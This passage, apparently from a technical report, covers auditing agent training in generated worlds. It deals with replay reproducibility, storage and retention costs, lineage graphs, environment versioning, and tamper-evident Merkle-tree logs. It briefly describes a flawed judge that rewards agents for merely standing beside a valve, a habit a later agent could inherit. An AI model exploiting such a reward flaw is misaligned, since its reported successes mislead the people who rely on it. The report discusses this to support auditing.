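Simulators usually work in a closed loop. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a library of such environments, queries the policy for an action at every step, and the policy and the configuration entirely determine the recorded data. This is reasonable when the simulator is exact. With a video model, a closed loop adds a second way for a replay to drift from the original episode. Suppose the policy turns left whenever a random draw falls below its probability of turning left. In the original episode, the draw was 0.620 and the probability was 0.618, so the agent turned right. In the replay, the draw is the same, but a few altered pixels raise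 the probability to 0.623, and the agent turns left into another corridor.

Even rare flips of this kind matter. If slightly altered frames change one action in a thousand, an episode with 2,880 actions has only a 6% chance of having no changed actions (0.999²⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 0.056). The paths rarely rejoin afterwards. When Gond and colleagues compared text that a model generated under different batch sizes, hundreds of tokens often matched before the first difference, but most answers had almost no run of matching tokens after it.

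An auditor who wants to know what happened in episode 417,203 should therefore start by replaying the logged actions, which keeps the agent on roughly the same route. But the agent cannot react to what the model generates. If the valve has drifted a metre to the left, the agent will reach for an empty wall. No policy would have acted this way, so nobody should score the replay or train on it.

A third test checks the policy without the world model. The auditor feeds the stored frames, which must be uncompressed, to the saved policy and compares its action probabilities with the logged ones. If they match and the open-loop video is exact, a closed-loop run should also be exact, and a mismatch would point to the random draws or the timing of the actions. If the open-loop video has drifted, a closed-loop mismatch doesn't identify the cause. Closed-loop runs are still useful for finding out how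 the agent would behave if it faced the same recipe again.

### What to keep for years

The most important item to keep is the world model's weights, in the number format that generated the episodes. An auditor who has the weights and a newer GPU may get a similar video, but the seed and prompt are useless for regeneration without the weights. A model with 16 billion weights in a 16-bit format takes up 32 gigabytes, less than the 38 gigabytes of episode logs for the invented run, so there is little excuse for deleting it. The archive needs every version used in training, here wm-3.2 and wm-3.3, along with the decoder that turns the model's compressed frames into pictures, the component that reads the prompt, and any helper models.

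The next item is a container image of the serving software, with its kernels and libraries. The image does not include the GPU driver and can't reproduce the GPU's rounding. Keeping a few old machines would solve this for as long as they run. Software emulation may be an alternative. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, which imitates the matrix arithmetic of several generations of Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, though about ten times more slowly.

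A customer who rents the world model can keep none of this. Given how the rented services behaved in the tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, the customer should assume that regeneration will fail and save the video during training. The storage required depends on how much of the video an audit needs. The alternative is a contract that requires the provider to preserve the weights and run them on request.

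Even a developer who owns the model is sometimes better off storing its output. *Have I Seen Enough?* stores the answer options that a generator model wrote, because recreating them would mean running the generator again, and calls the stored file "the definition of that benchmark rather than a cache of it". By the same reasoning, a developer should keep the video of any episode that fails the regeneration test.

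## What full experience logs cost and which parts to keep

Video takes up nearly all the storage for a run in a learned world. An uncompressed 720p frame has 1,280 × 720 pixels of three bytes each, or 2.76 MB. At 24 frames a second, that is 66 MB a second and 7.96 GB for a two-minute episode, so the 1,000,000 episodes of the invented run would take up about 8,000 TB. Ordinary video compression at 5 megabits a second reduces an episode to 75 MB and the run to 75 TB. The episode logs and frame hashes add about 46 KB per episode, or 46 GB for the run.

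Sound adds little to the size of a log. Genie 4 generates music, ambient noise and dialogue along with the picture, according to The Indian Express, and compressed audio at 128 kilobits a second would add about 2 MB per episode. Text environments need even less storage. If an agent reads and writes 20,000 tokens per episode, and each token takes 8 bytes including its log-probability, a million episodes take up 160 GB, so developers who train agents in text or code can keep everything.

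### Copies that look right and copies that are exact

Ordinary video compression is lossy. It discards detail that a viewer is unlikely to miss but that may still affect a policy. In *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot arm performed household tasks while its policy received only decompressed camera images. In the published examples, the arm succeeded with one compressor and failed with another at a similar bitrate. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

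Lossy video seems good enough for training a new policy. *V-CAGE* (2026) retrained a robot policy on heavily compressed recordings of four tasks, and its success rates were 52%, 50%, 100% and 28%, compared with 54%, 54%, 100% and 25% with the raw data. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested lossy video in *Robo-DM*, a toolkit for storing robot data. One policy had a validation error of 1.91 when trained on lossy video and 1.86 when trained on the original. Another robot, trained on recordings compressed 75-fold, put a toy tiger in a bowl in 15 out of 15 trials, but they did not test a version trained on the originals.

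None of this helps someone who wants to recompute an old update, because they cannot tell whether a mismatch in the weights comes from the compression or from a false record. The 75 terabytes are therefore enough for viewing the run but not for recomputing it, unless the agent saw the compressed video. A developer could arrange this by compressing and decompressing each frame before passing it to the policy. The small file would then decompress to exactly what the agent saw, provided that the software always gives the same result. This would add some delay and make the picture slightly worse during training.

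An alternative is lossless compression, which made the files in four robot datasets that Chen and colleagues converted 4 to 12 times smaller than uncompressed storage. At an assumed factor of 5, the hypothetical run would need 1.6 petabytes. The log reproduces the policy's input exactly only if the policy receives 8-bit frames, because an 8-bit file cannot exactly store the finer values that a decoder produces internally.

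A compromise is to store the world model's latents, the compact internal codes that its decoder turns into pictures. The model produces the latents before the frames, so the server only has to copy them. The game model in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), for example, produces 10 sets of latents a second, which its decoder turns into 20 frames. Suppose that the invented world model's encoder shrinks the picture 8-fold in width and height and 4-fold in time, and stores 16 two-byte numbers at each position. Four frames then take up 160 × 90 × 16 × 2 = 460,800 bytes, 1/24 of their raw size, and the run takes up 332 terabytes.

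Turning latents back into frames requires the decoder's weights, and the frames will match the originals exactly only if the decoder runs exactly as it did in training. Decoding feeds nothing back into the policy or the world model, so a rounding difference should stay small instead of growing throughout the episode. The frame hashes in the log can confirm an exact match. A customer who rents a world model will probably receive only finished video, not latents.

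### How robot researchers store trajectories

Robotics has the largest public collections of comparable data. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models on Robotic Learning Tasks* (2024) describes Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of more than 1 million real trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. Version 1.1 takes up 8,964 GB, according to Chen and colleagues, or roughly 9 MB per trajectory. That is far less than a two-minute video episode, mainly because many of these trajectories are only a few dozen frames long. Chen and colleagues compared the main storage formats:

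| Format | Compression | Bridge (25,460 episodes) | Door Opening (435 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDF5 | none | 779 GB | 35.4 GB |
| RLDS | lossless | 387 GB | 7.1 GB |
| Robo-DM, lossless | lossless | 115 GB | 2.9 GB |
| LeRobot | lossy | 16.3 GB | 0.38 GB |
| Robo-DM | lossy | 5.3 GB | 0.10 GB |

RLDS, the format of Open X-Embodiment, stores whole episodes as serialised arrays that training software can load directly. LeRobot, Hugging Face's format, splits each episode, putting states, actions and metadata in Parquet files (compressed tables) that refer to MP4 video files (*GR00T N1*, 2025). *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a similar layout, with one MP4 file per camera and HDF5 for states and commands. It adds an index of each episode's location, length and available cameras, so that software can choose episodes without opening them. Robo-DM puts everything into one time-stamped file based on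 the MKV video format, which makes it harder for a video and its actions to become separated.

Converting a log between formats can lose data. Chen and colleagues found that the official conversion from RLDS to LeRobot leaves out depth images and some action streams. Developers should therefore compare the fields and episode counts of the two versions before deleting the original.

A split layout would work well for the invented run, because software that searches for dark rooms or low rewards would read only the tables. Each table should cover many episodes, because cloud providers charge extra for small files. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* price page, the two cheapest archive classes add 40 KB of billable metadata to every object, which would nearly double a 46-kilobyte record. On Google's cheapest class, uploading a million separate records would cost $50, about 80 times the cost of storing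 them for a year. Writing one table per update would reduce the upload cost to five cents.

### What storage costs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists four main storage classes in its standard regions. Converted to monthly rates, they cost about $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) for Standard, $0.01 for Nearline, $0.004 for Coldline and $0.0012 for Archive. The table applies the Standard and Archive rates to the run.

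| What the developer keeps | Per episode | Whole run | A year in Standard | A year in Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 7.96 GB | 7.96 PB | $1,780,000 | $107,000 |
| Lossless video (assumed 5 times smaller) | 1.59 GB | 1.59 PB | $356,000 | $21,400 |
| Latents (assumed 24 times smaller) | 332 MB | 332 TB | $74,200 | $4,450 |
| Lossy video at 5 Mbit/s | 75 MB | 75 TB | $16,800 | $1,010 |
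| Episode logs and frame hashes | 46 KB | 46 GB | $10 | under $1 |

Archive storage is cheap, but reading data from it is expensive. Google Cloud charges $0.05 per gibibyte for retrieval, so reading all the lossy video once costs about $3,500, more than storing it for three years. Sending it over the internet adds about $7,800. Chen and colleagues make the same point about Open X-Embodiment, which costs $172 a month to store and between $172 and $1,540 each time someone downloads all of it. Transfers within one Google Cloud location are free, so outside auditors should work on machines in the same location as the data.

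### What regeneration costs

Instead of storing video, one can regenerate it on request. The cost depends mainly on k, the number of accelerator-hours (hours of one GPU or similar chip) the world model needs per hour of video. The run contains 33,333 hours of video, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rent of an Nvidia H100 at $3.92 an hour in November 2026. If k is 1, regenerating the run once costs about $131,000 at that rate. It would cost $173,000 at the H100 rate of $5.191 in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a table due for revision in October 2026, and about $70,000 on interruptible machines, which Sarı finds are about 46% cheaper.

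A value of 1 is a plausible assumption for a model like Genie. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, DeepMind's Fruchter says each Project Genie user has a chip "dedicated" to their session. The type of chip is not public.

Published systems differ widely in the hardware they need and the speed they reach. *ABot-World-0* (2026) generates up to 16 frames a second at 1280×704 on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reaches 30 frames a second for one camera on a single, much more expensive GPU. *WorldPlay* (2025) needs eight H800s for 720p at 24 frames a second, the format of the invented run. *UniWorld* (2026) reaches 14.5 frames a second on eight H100s at a smaller 960×544. *CustomX* (2025) does not run in real time at this resolution and takes 159 seconds on eight H100s to generate a 93-frame clip. The estimates below use Sarı's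 median prices and assume that an H800 costs the same as an H100.

| System | Accelerator-hours per hour of video (k) | Rent per accelerator-hour | Regenerating the run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ABot-World-0* | 1.5 | $0.72 | $36,000 |
| *WorldPlay* | 8 | $3.92 | $1,050,000 |
| *UniWorld* | 13.3 | $3.92 | $1,730,000 |
| *CustomX* | 328 | $3.92 | $42,900,000 |

Adding cameras increases both compute and storage. The driving simulator in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) uses 32 GPUs to generate seven camera views at 23.2 frames a second. An hour of driving at 24 frames a second would therefore take about 33 GPU-hours to generate, and seven videos would need storing instead of one.

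Storage and regeneration cost the same after

T = k·g / (s·v)

months, where g is the rent per accelerator-hour, s is the monthly storage rate per gibibyte, and v is the size of an hour of video in gibibytes. An hour of lossy video takes up about 2.1 gibibytes. With k = 1 and Archive storage, T is 3.92 / (0.0012 × 2.1), or about 1,560 months, which is 130 years. The developer should simply keep the lossy video. For lossless video, T is about six years, and for raw frames it is 15 months.

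This formula is based on regenerating the whole run, which is unlikely to happen. Regenerating 1% of the episodes for an audit would cost about $1,300. If regeneration is exact, it is the cheaper way to get the frames for a few episodes. Otherwise, it cannot recover the original frames, and the developer has to decide during training which ones to save.

### A retention scheme

There seems to be no published retention standard for generated environments. A reasonable scheme, worked out here from the prices above, is to keep the items that are cheap to store for every episode and the exact frames for only some episodes. In the table, flagged episodes are those that an automatic check or a person marked as unusual, and we assume they make up 4% of the run.

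| What the developer keeps | Episodes | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode logs and frame hashes | all | permanently | under $1 a year |
| Lossy video | all | five years | $1,010 a year |
| Lossless video | all | 14 days | $13,700 once |
| Lossless video, random sample | 30,000 | five years | $640 a year |
| Lossless video, whole batches | 10,000 | five years | $210 a year |
| Lossless video, flagged episodes | 40,000 | five years | $850 a year |

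The total is about $27,000 over five years, a fifth of what it would cost to generate the video once at k = 1. Half of the $27,000 pays for the 14-day window, so the window's length is the most important setting. It has to be longer than the slowest check takes to flag a problem, because the exact frames are deleted when the window ends. In the invented run, the software compares the mix of worlds with the plan every 100 updates. If the run does ten updates a day, a problem can go unnoticed for ten days, so a 14-day window leaves a margin of only four days.

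Storing lossless video in Standard for 22 days costs as much as storing it in Archive for a year, so a longer window soon stops making sense. Moving everything to Archive and deleting it after a month doesn't save money, because Google Cloud charges for at least 365 days there.

A random sample of 30,000 episodes contains only about 30 of the 1,000 episodes in each update, which is too few to recompute the update. The developer should therefore also pick ten updates at random and keep their complete batches, along with the weights from just before each update.

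### How large a random sample to keep

Suppose that a fraction p of the episodes are of some kind that nobody thought to look for, such as rooms where the valve passes through the wall. The chance that one randomly chosen episode is not of this kind is 1 − p, and the chance that n independently chosen episodes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

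If p is 1 in 10,000, the run contains about 100 such episodes. A sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. A 95% chance requires sampling about 3/p episodes. The sample of 30,000 has only a 26% chance of including an episode of a kind that occurs once in 100,000.

Finding one example of a rare kind of episode is much easier than estimating how common that kind is. A sample of 30,000 episodes contains, on average, three of a kind that occurs once in 10,000. An auditor who finds exactly three can conclude with 95% confidence only that the full run of 1,000,000 episodes contains between about 20 and 290. The lossy video helps because software can search all 1,000,000 episodes once the auditor knows what to look for.

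The software should choose the sampled episodes at random before their outcomes are available, and the sample should include crashed and rejected episodes. Drawing 30 episodes from every update ensures that the sample covers both the early and final weeks of training.

### Why flagged episodes are not enough

Keeping only flagged episodes saves the ones people are most likely to look at, but it can miss problems the developers did not expect. If the judge passes agents that merely stand beside the valve, those episodes look like ordinary successes and are not flagged.

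Keeping only flagged episodes can also create patterns that did not exist in the run. Suppose the software flags an episode if its frames look faulty or its reward is zero, and each happens independently in 2% of the 1,000,000 episodes. Then 20,000 episodes have faulty frames, of which 400 have zero reward, and another 19,600 have normal frames and zero reward. In an archive of only these 39,600 episodes, 2% of those with faulty frames have zero reward, compared with 100% of those with normal frames. An auditor could wrongly conclude that faulty frames help the agent.

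The auditor can correct this with the random sample if the log includes each episode's probability of being kept, which in this scheme is 1 for flagged episodes and 0.03 for the others. The auditor counts each episode as 1 divided by its probability, so every unflagged episode in the sample stands for about 33. The sample should contain about 28,812 of the 960,400 unflagged episodes, and these count as 28,812 / 0.03 = 960,400. The rate of zero reward among normal episodes is then 19,600 / 980,000, or 2%, the same as among the faulty ones.

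### Logs that nobody reads

Hardly anyone is likely to read most of the episodes in a full log, which is one objection to keeping them all, but storage companies charge less for data that is rarely read. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, worked out the cost of storing 3 petabytes in 6 million files. It found that Coldline storage could be up to four times cheaper than Standard if users read only a handful of files a month, but would cost nearly the same if they read the whole archive every month.

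The objection is convincing for raw frames, which would cost $107,000 a year to store even in Archive, but much weaker for lossy video, which would cost about $5,000 over five years. The developers cannot know in advance which episodes an investigator will need, and any episode they discard is lost permanently if regeneration fails.

Nobody notices when files in an unread archive are damaged or when the software that opens them stops working. A developer can check for both problems by opening 100 randomly chosen videos every three months and comparing each file with its logged hash. On Google Cloud, retrieving 100 lossy videos from Archive costs about 35 cents, plus half a cent in operation charges.

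## Tracking lineage from environment to trained model

Once the logs and videos are in storage, anyone with access can look up a single episode. Finding the environments a trained agent learned in, or every checkpoint a faulty world model affected, is harder because it requires links between records. A lineage graph stores these links, from prompts and world models through episodes and filters to training updates and checkpoints.

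### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, supplies a general vocabulary for such graphs. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or running piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. A log can call PROV's agents "responsible parties" to avoid confusion with the agent in training.

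An entity's fixed aspects matter because the thing it describes can change. In one of W3C's examples, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can count as two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". Likewise, the policies before and after update 418 are two entities, even if the server saves both under the same file name.

Each line below shows one activity in the invented run, with the entities it used on the left and the entity it generated on the right.

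```
wm-3.2 + prompt + policy 417  ->  play episode 417,203  ->  trajectory
trajectory + judge-2          ->  score                 ->  reward 0.46
trajectories + rewards        ->  filter                ->  batch 418
batch 418 + policy 417        ->  update 418            ->  policy 418
```

PROV's own relations, such as "used" and "wasDerivedFrom", point the other way, from a result back to its sources.

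PROV also covers delegation, in which one party acts for another that keeps some of the responsibility. If a model wrote the event that switched off the warehouse lights, the graph can link the event to that model and the model to the head of environments. An activity can also follow a plan, which PROV treats as an entity with its own history. Version 1.0 of the run's reward report, which gives the share of dark worlds as 20%, would fit well as the plan linked to the updates.

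The graph needs little new data, because the episode records already contain the update number and the hashes of the world model, policy and judge. The only addition is a table with one row per update, giving the hashes of the weights before and after, the batch and the learning settings. At about 130 bytes per row, the table takes up 130 kilobytes for the whole run.

### Two queries on the invented run

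Suppose the developers saved the weights every 50 updates, which gives 20 checkpoints, and want to know which of them trained on episodes from world-model version 3. Software selects the episodes whose worlds that model generated, looks up the updates that used them, and finds every checkpoint descended from those updates. The answer depends on which models "version 3" covers. Wm-3.2 and wm-3.3 together generated every world in the run, so a search for both returns all 20 checkpoints. A search for the hash of wm-3.3 returns only the ten from update 550 onwards, because the developers switched models after update 520.

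The share of training episodes that came from wm-3.3 varies widely across these ten checkpoints. Before filtering, wm-3.3 supplied 30,000 of the 550,000 episodes behind checkpoint 550 (5.5%) and 480,000 of the 1,000,000 behind the final one (48%). The query should therefore return each checkpoint's share as well as the list of checkpoints.

Comparing update numbers would be enough here only because the run never went back to an earlier checkpoint. If the team had returned to checkpoint 500 after a failure and restarted with wm-3.2, the run would have two checkpoints numbered 550, one of which was never trained on wm-3.3. Software that traces lineage through the hashes of the weights can tell them apart.

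To find the prompts behind checkpoint 600, software traces update 600 to its batch, the episodes in that batch and their prompts. It then moves to the weights before that update and repeats the process back to the start of training. This can return up to 600,000 prompts, so developers will usually want only those used since the previous checkpoint, or a count by type of world.

For this query the software has to choose which links to follow. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. Likewise, the trained model does not derive from rejected episodes. After update 520, the blank-frame check cut the dark share of the training episodes from 20% to 8%. If it rejected no bright worlds, it must have rejected about 130 of the 200 dark episodes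 in each batch, or about 10,400 over 80 updates.

When a query follows every "used" link through the filter, 20% of the prompts it returns are dark, compared with 8% when it follows only derivation links. An auditor needs both numbers because the difference suggests that the filter lowered the share of dark prompts.

### What experiment trackers record

Many teams already use software that builds part of such a graph. The table describes four common tools in their usual setup. Here, "Git commit" means the hash that Git, the standard version-control program, gives each saved state of the code.

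| Tool | What it records | What a run with generated environments has to add |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow | start and end times, user, script, usually the Git commit; settings, metrics and files that the code logs | batches, updates and filter decisions |
| Weights & Biases Artifacts | versions of files with checksums, and a graph of which run read or wrote each version | a declaration in the code for every batch and every new model |
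| DVC | hashes of the inputs and outputs that the developer lists for each step of a pipeline | everything that appears and disappears within a step |
| ML Metadata | artifacts, executions and the links between them, as the pipeline reports them | definitions for episodes and updates, and code that reports them |

ML Metadata is the closest to PROV, since its artifacts and executions correspond to PROV's entities and activities. But developers usually set up all four to record a training run as a single step that takes in data and outputs a model. This suits a fixed dataset. In the invented run, no episode exists when the step begins, and wm-3.3 is introduced halfway through. The tracker would record a prompt template, a few models and a final policy, but nothing that happened in between.

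The training code can register each batch as soon as it is complete, with the batch's episode records in one table. A run with a million episodes in 1,000 batches then adds 1,000 items to the tracker instead of a million. The code also has to register any new world model, judge or environment program when it first appears, with links to its parents. In a system like POET, courses and walkers need separate parent links.

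In text environments, the graph also has to link to the right copy of the episode. During the training of Avalon-M1, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) worked with ordinary messages, while the model server kept the exact token IDs it had sampled. Zarov and colleagues tokenize only new text from other sources, which leaves the model's own output unchanged. The graph should therefore link to the server's copy. Their environments also run in containers that the system creates on demand and removes when idle. A container's name is useless after its removal, so the graph needs the hash of the image the container came from.

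### Where the chain breaks

Each episode in the invented run is used in one update. Many algorithms instead keep a replay buffer, a store of recent experience from which each update draws at random. Suppose the buffer holds the latest 50,000 episodes and every update draws 1,000 of them. Episodes from wm-3.2 would then stay in the buffer for 50 updates after the switch to wm-3.3. If the log identifies only the buffer, nobody can tell which episodes an update used. Each episode has a 2% chance per update of being drawn, so about 36% of episodes (0.98⁵⁰) would leave the buffer without affecting the weights. Logging the 1,000 identifiers for each draw would take about 4 kilobytes per update, or 4 megabytes for the run.

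Reweighting makes a simple count of episodes misleading. If a batch has 100 dark episodes with a weight of 0.2 and 900 bright ones with a weight of 1, the dark share is 10% by number but only 20/920, or 2.2%, by weight. The record linking an episode to an update therefore has to include the episode's weight at that update, since algorithms that reuse experience may change the weight each time.

Lineage records often stop when a team reuses episodes to fine-tune a later model. Suppose a colleague exports 20,000 successful warehouse episodes as examples for a new agent and keeps only the observations and actions. Some of them count as successes only because judge-2 passed an agent that stood beside the valve. The new agent may learn this habit, even though judge-2 was not used in its own training. If somebody later discovers the judge's fault and searches for affected models, they will miss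 this one unless each exported example still has its episode identifier. Matching the examples to the old log by their hashes works only if the export left the data unchanged.

When an outside vendor builds an environment, the buyer does not record its history. The buyer can hash the delivered files but has to rely on the vendor to say which model wrote the tasks and what data went into them. In PROV, a set of provenance statements can be stored as a bundle, which has its own provenance. The buyer can store the vendor's account as a bundle and attribute it to the vendor, so that an auditor can distinguish what the buyer observed from what the vendor claimed. The vendor could still change its account later, which is one reason to add signatures. If the vendor runs the environment on its own servers, as with a rented world model, the buyer has no files to hash.

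*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes a partly automated process that collected 146 libraries, containing about 15,000 environments, from public GitHub repositories. The libraries needed conflicting versions of Python and other software, so the developers put each one in its own container. To trace an agent back to this code, a log would need 146 commits and 146 image hashes, far fewer entries than there are environments.

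### How environment hubs handle versions

Developers increasingly get environments from public hubs. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on an open language model, explains that many training frameworks keep environments in subfolders of the training code, which complicates versioning and makes variants hard to compare. The model's developer, Prime Intellect, runs a hub that packages each environment as a separate Python module with dependencies that users can pin. According to Prime Intellect's user guide, *environments hub*, an environment's author sets its version number, and users can install that exact version with "my-env==0.1.0" or omit the number to get the latest one.

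*CUBE* (2026), a proposed standard for agent benchmarks, compares several other hubs. Harbor identifies a set of tasks by its name and version. NeMo Gym keeps environments on GitHub and datasets on Hugging Face, so a complete record must include a version from each.

OpenEnv has the broadest backing. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced in June that a committee of nine organisations, including Meta's PyTorch group, Nvidia and Prime Intellect, would coordinate it. The announcement describes OpenEnv as a common way to publish, deploy and call environments, with rewards and training loops left to other libraries. The project also plans to connect environments to tasks in separate datasets. This flexibility makes lineage harder to track, because an OpenEnv version does not determine the reward, and the tasks may soon need a version of their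 own.

Hugging Face explains that OpenEnv environments on its platform are Git repositories, so every change has a commit that a user can log. But the name used to load an environment may not identify its version. The examples in Hugging Face's *Packaging & Deploying* use "my-org/my-env" and "my-env:latest". Neither contains a fixed version, and a publisher can attach the label "latest" to a newer image at any time. The configuration file may not identify the environment's version either. The one devxpy published in *rl_hack* for an office-onboarding environment has six fields, and its only version number is that of the file format.

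Even a commit may not identify which game the agent played. In the packaging guide, a sample configuration file sets the game to "catch", but a sample publishing command overrides it with "tic_tac_toe", so recording only the commit would identify the wrong game. Two builds of the same commit can also differ, because the guide's build template starts from a base image labelled "latest" and, if the file that fixes package versions is missing, chooses the versions during the build. Copies of an environment are independent and can have their own settings.

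To be safe, a developer who trains on an OpenEnv environment should log the commit, the hash of the built image, the settings used, and the versions of the reward code and task set.

### A simulator with sources, and an incomplete audit

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, built a simulator with unusually well-documented lineage. Their system, Trace2Env, converts recordings of agents at work into a "worldbook", a written description of how an environment behaves, which a second language model consults to imitate the environment. The worldbook contains the recorded turns along with general rules, notes and examples, and every rule and example links to the episodes and turns that support it.

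In one test, an agent typed an 80-line script into a simulated terminal, and the simulator had to predict the screen. Nothing earlier in the episode showed how the terminal displays multi-line input. The worldbook had a note that such lines start with ">", linked to recordings of the same behaviour from three other tasks so that readers can check it. With this help, the prediction scored 90 out of 100, compared with 30 for a model without the worldbook.

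Knowing which tasks had gone into the worldbook also made it possible to check whether the simulator was only repeating what it had seen. Of the 354 terminal test cases, 42 came from tasks that were also in the worldbook. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the worldbook raised the score by 17.9 points on those cases and by 3.7 on the rest. On its own, the overall gain of 5.4 points would have overstated the improvement on new tasks.

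Lineage is easier to track for Trace2Env than for a trained agent, because the worldbook is text and no weights change. A rule may rest on a few recordings, whereas a policy's weights depend on every batch it was trained on, and a lineage graph cannot show which of those episodes mattered. The paper's ablations remove the rules, the recordings and parts of the simulator to measure what each contributes, but do not test whether the links are accurate. The paper leaves training agents in such simulators to future work.

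In the second case, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct their own training and succeeded only in part. For *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, they fine-tuned language models on correct examples of table-processing tasks with 4, 8 or 16 steps, using supervised learning without rewards. For the three runs of their largest model, they worked out from the sampling seed which examples training had used. The 8-step run had used only 800 of its 1,600 examples, while the 16-step run had used all 3,200 twice. Their token counts for these examples matched the logged totals exactly, at 493,030 and 5,207,038.

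The audit also found that the 16-step run processed 64 examples per update, while the other two processed eight. All three runs had 100 updates, so comparing them by update would have hidden an eightfold difference in data.

Nie and colleagues no longer had the exact launch arguments and could not determine how many GPUs had done the computing in the 16-step run. They also don't know what data any unrecorded failed attempts used. They warn that a seed does not fully identify a test task without the settings of the program that generated the task.

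The matching token totals are strong evidence, though not proof, since swapping two examples of equal length would leave the total unchanged. The method also relied on using the seed to select rows from a file of examples that existed before training. A reinforcement learning run has no such file, so if the list of episodes in a batch were missing from its log, the seed could not be used to recover it.

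Converting a model file can break a link in the lineage even when the weights stay the same. Nie and colleagues had to rename 512 entries in the file, without changing any values, to load the trained weights into their test software. The renamed file has a different hash, so the graph needs a record of the conversion to connect the tested model to the trained one.

The other losses would be easy to prevent. Before the first update, the program that starts a run can save the full launch command, the GPU count and the generator's settings, which take up a few kilobytes. It should also give every attempt, including those that crash, its own identifier.

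## Making the log tamper-evident

The developer controls the storage that holds the logs, lineage graph and videos. Suppose the agent from the invented run is deployed in a real warehouse and fails to close a valve during a power cut. Investigators ask how much practice it had in the dark. According to the log, a faulty check rejected about 10,400 dark episodes. Anyone with write access to the database could relabel those episodes as accepted, and the edited log would look as consistent as the original.

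No technique can stop developers from editing their own files. A tamper-evident log is one in which an outsider can detect the edit afterwards.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line prompt or an 8-gigabyte video. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a developer hands over the hash of a file, whoever holds it can detect a later swap by hashing the file again and comparing the two values.

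A hash chain protects a whole series of records with one value. Each step hashes the previous result together with the next record:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(recordₜ)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The last value depends on every record, so one edit anywhere changes it. But checking a single record is laborious. To link episode 417,203 to the end of a chain of 1,000,000 episodes, an auditor needs the hashes of all 582,797 later records, or about 18.6 MB.

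A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. The example below hashes the raw rewards of four episodes with a toy function simple enough to calculate by hand. The hash of a record x is the last two digits of 9x + 2, so 46 gives 416, which becomes 16. Two hashes a and b combine into the last two digits of 3a + 7b + 1.

```
root:              84
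                 /    \
pairs:        66        55
             /  \      /  \
hashes:    16    31  10    32
            |     |   |     |
records:   46    81  12    70
```

Suppose the developer has published the root, 84, and later changes the first reward from 46 to 52 to turn a failure into a success. The reward's hash becomes 70, the left pair's hash becomes 28, and the root becomes 70, which no longer matches the published 84.

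To prove that 46 is in the log, the developer reveals only 31 and 55. The auditor hashes 46 to get 16, combines that with 31 to get 66, and combines that with 55 to get 84. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one of a million episodes takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The toy hash offers no security. A forger could change the first reward to 52 and the second from 81 to 7, and the root would still be 84. No known method can find such a substitution when the hash is SHA-256.

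*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) builds its hash tree by putting one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. It carries an unpaired last hash up to the next level. Some designs duplicate that hash instead, which lets two different logs have the same root. For example, in a tree over 1,000,000 episodes, the first level with an odd number of hashes has 15,625, each covering 64 episodes. If the last hash is duplicated, a log that lists the final 64 episodes twice has the same root as the true log. Publishing the number of records along with the root distinguishes the two.

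### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A root is useful only if someone other than the developer has a copy and knows whose it is and when it dates from. To show whose it is, the developer adds a digital signature using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature does not establish the date, because the developer can sign a different root next year and claim that it is the old one. To establish the date, a separate organisation called a timestamp authority signs the root together with the current time.

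The web has a more public arrangement called Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities issue the certificates browsers use to check that a site is genuine, and an impostor with a wrongly issued one can pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency keeps certificates in public logs that allow additions but not deletions. A log returns a signed timestamp for each new entry, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, so a developer could submit the roots of a training log.

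Each new root must cover the records under the last one, unchanged, plus any added since. In the toy tree, suppose the developer published 66 when the log had two records and 84 when it had four. Revealing 55 proves that the first two records did not change, because 66 and 55 combine to 84. For a million episodes, such a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

The log's operator could still cheat by showing one tree to the developer and another to the auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave its solution to others. One remedy is to have outside witnesses check each new root for consistency and sign it in a format that *tlog cosignature* specifies. Sigsum (2022), a project that builds such logs, cautions on its mailing list that one witness's signature shows only that this witness saw no conflicting tree. An auditor should therefore require signatures from several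 independent witnesses.

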